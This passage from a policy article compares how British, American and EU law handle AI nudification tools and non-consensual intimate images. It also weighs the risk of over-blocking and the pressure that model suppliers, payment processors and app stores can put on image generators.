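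In Britain, the new offence for CSAM tools does not apply because the woman is an adult. The Online Safety Act clearly applies to the network, which must remove the picture swiftly. Whether the Act applies to the editor depends on how the product works, for example whether users can share pictures inside it. The man has committed a crime by sharing the picture without her consent.

In the United States, if her request is valid, the network must remove the picture by nine o'clock on Wednesday morning. It must also remove any identical copies it knows about, but she may have to send another request for a cropped version. The man may have committed a federal crime by publishing the picture. The federal removal rules don't apply to the editor if it neither hosts such pictures nor runs a forum.

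Once the picture is online, the American rule gives her the clearest deadline for its removal. Only the European ban creates general pressure for the image editor to block the man's request, and only blocking it would have spared her the experience.

### Do these duties make over-blocking worse?

A company facing a fine of 7 percent of its turnover may block far more than the law forbids. The risk of a fine for missing prohibited content gives it a reason to lower its threshold for blocking, and none of these laws fines a company for refusing to generate a lawful nude.

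The European Union replies that the ban is "closely tailored". Its rule on intimate material doesn't cover unidentifiable people, cartoonish bodies or non-realistic artistic nudes. It also allows consensual images, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*. The rule applies to images, video, audio and similar material, so it gives companies no reason to block a love scene or a murder in a novel. The art teacher's oil painting of an imaginary woman by a window is also lawful.

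That is a good answer to the claim that the law bans art, but only a partial answer to the worry about filters, because a filter can't detect whether a woman in a picture is real or has agreed to appear. A company can still follow the law fairly closely by refusing to expose more of anyone's body in an uploaded photograph, refusing nudes of named people, and allowing nudes of invented figures. This would wrongly block some people who want nude pictures of themselves, but it would allow most fiction and art. The law doesn't require a company to ban all nudity, though that is the cheapest way to comply.

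The objection is stronger for drawings of children. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, the new offence also covers tools for making "prohibited images", which include some drawings. A cautious company might refuse to generate a comic about a child's recovery from abuse, even though nothing in it is sexual. Regulators could find out whether this happens by asking companies how often their filters wrongly block requests, as well as how often they miss ones they should block.

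### Pressure from other businesses

A company that runs an AI generator also depends on businesses that can stop serving it without a court order. OpenAI's pressure on Latitude in 2021 showed how much power a model supplier has over a small customer. Payment companies have similar power, and their conditions can be stricter than the law.

Civitai, a site for sharing image models, lost the ability to take card payments in May 2025 because its payment processor did not want to support AI-generated explicit material, much of which was lawful. That month it also banned models and images that depict real people, which probably did more against non-consensual imagery than a nudity filter could have. But because a site in this position is responding to a contract, outsiders may never learn what the processor demanded or whether the new rules worked.

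Governments can put pressure on the companies that apps depend on to reach users. On 2 December, the European Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop the spread of nudification apps, and noted that app stores are often the main way people get them. Removing an app from two stores is much quicker than finding its owner, but it doesn't stop people from using a website in a browser.
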